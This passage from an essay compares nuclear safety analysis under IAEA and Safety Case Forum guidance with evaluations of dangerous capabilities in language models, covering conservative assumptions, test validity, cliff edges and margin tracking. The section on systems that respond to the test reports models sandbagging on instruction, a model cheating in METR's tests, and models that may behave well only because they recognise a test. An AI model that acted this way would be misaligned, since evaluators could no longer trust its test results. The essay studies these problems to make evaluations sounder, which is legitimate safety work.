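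Engineers can't be sure that their lists of possible faults are complete either. The IAEA advises them to search for faults systematically, compare their list with those for similar plants, and review it throughout the plant's life. They may still misjudge the faults they find. The Safety Case Forum describes an analyst who knew of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and assumed one fire every 10,000 years. But engineers' lists cover a machine with a known purpose and known parts, while a general-purpose model can take on tasks that nobody planned for.

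Engineers can also rule out some combinations of conditions with more confidence than evaluators can. The IAEA lets them ignore combinations of starting conditions that cannot occur together, such as reactor fuel's greatest leftover heat and its most uneven distribution of power, which occur at different points in the fuel's life. An evaluator has weaker grounds for ruling out a setting that both solves the most tasks and costs the least, because this conflict depends partly on the price of computation, and a cheaper service could remove it within months.

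### Checking the test against reality

Before analysts rely on a simulation program, they compare it with the physical world. The IAEA describes four kinds of evidence: simple problems, some with exact solutions; experiments on one effect at a time; experiments that combine most of the relevant processes; and tests or past events at real plants. If a program is meant to be conservative for some criterion, analysts must show that its predictions for that criterion are worse than the experimental results.

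Evaluators have one advantage here because they run the actual model rather than a simulation of it. But the practice network is still a stand-in for a real target, and nobody can ethically attack a hundred hospitals to check the scores. Real attacks provide some evidence, but they mostly show what attackers chose to do, and successful intrusions may never be discovered.

Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem when they experiment on small models of a reactor. The IAEA advises them to record which effects each model represents correctly and which it does not, and to deal with the missing effects in some other way. They can estimate those effects using scaling laws and larger experiments. A similar record for AISI's Zero Energy network would include the absence of defenders, which made the attack easier, and the agents' lack of internet access, which probably made it harder.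 But AISI has no established way to convert a score on Zero Energy into a success rate against a defended company.

The IAEA warns that an analyst's choices can also strongly affect a simulation's results, particularly when there are no measurements to compare the results with. It relies on detailed procedures and user guidelines to reduce this effect. METR's elicitation guidelines have a similar purpose, and evaluators can further check a score by asking another team to try to beat it.

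### Systems that respond to the test

A steel pipe under pressure behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but a language model may behave differently if anything in its prompt or environment suggests a test. The models in Niyigaba and colleagues' study sandbagged when told to, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, but neither result shows how often a model sandbags in an ordinary evaluation without being told to.

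The possibility is still enough to undermine the statistics. Fifty-nine passes support a claim about deployment only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in use. If it behaves well because it recognises a test, even 59,000 passes would not support that claim. Navaie argues that an apparent pass may even be a sign of deception. That seems right only when there is some other reason for suspicion, since an honest model would also pass.

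Nuclear plants have to deal with people who respond to safety measures, including attackers. But the IAEA's guide to deterministic analysis leaves out nuclear security, which other IAEA publications cover, and the guide's methods for choosing inputs are meant for accidents. An evaluator who uses these methods to support a claim about misuse has to add the attacker, and one who uses them to support a claim about the model's own behaviour has to add the possibility that the model is hiding something.

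| Condition | Nuclear and structural engineering | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous direction is known | Often, from physics | For a few controls, such as the token budget |
| The inputs have limits | Mostly, through operating limits | Some controls, but not prompts or future techniques |
| Tests match reality | Experiments and plant data can show this | Few data connect test scores with real harm |
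| The system ignores the test | Yes, for physical parts | Not reliably |

The IAEA's guide contains no remedy for the last condition. Sensitivity studies, larger samples and enforced limits would reduce the other problems but not eliminate them.

### Practices that transfer

Much of what evaluators can borrow from engineering doesn't depend on physics. The laboratory can choose cautious assumptions separately for each metric and vary several controls together. It can also run a realistic case alongside the cautious one, as the Safety Case Forum suggests, to see how much caution it has added. For the coding assistant, the cautious estimate is 550 successful break-ins per 1,000 jobs, which assumes the model always tries, and the realistic estimate is about one, which uses the model's measured rate of attempts.

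Engineers also look for cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. A sea wall may hold back a tsunami of the height its designers assumed, while a slightly higher wave floods the whole plant. If the laboratory assumes attackers will spend at most $20 per task, it can run a sample of tasks at $40. A large increase in the score would mean that a modest fall in prices could make the claim false, while a small increase would suggest that the claim doesn't depend much on the exact limit.

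It is also useful to analyse extreme cases separately. The Safety Case Forum describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The most active consignment had 29, nearly a hundred times the average. Treating every consignment as if it were the most active could lead to needless precautions, and using the average would miss the danger from the most active ones. The Forum suggests handling the top 1 per cent as a separate case, with extra protection where that is practical. Likewise, if a few trusted customers have an unfiltered model and large budgets, a developer could assess them separately from the general public. This works only if the developer can keep the two groups apart.

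The Safety Case Forum also asks analysts to label each assumption as cautious or optimistic. "Helpful-only version" would count as cautious in the laboratory's report on break-ins, while "no internet access" and "no evidence of sandbagging" would count as optimistic. Readers could then see that a report with many cautious assumptions may still give too low an estimate.

Finally, analysts should track how they use their margins. The Forum warns that people may answer a series of new problems by citing the same margin each time, until none is left. The laboratory's model solved 68 tasks in its best setting, seven below the threshold of 75. Its evaluators could argue that this gap covers the missing internet access, which might be worth four tasks. A month later they could use the same gap to cover an untested scaffold, and then a larger token budget, each worth perhaps four more. Each argument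 sounds reasonable by itself, but if the gains add up, all three would raise the score to 80.
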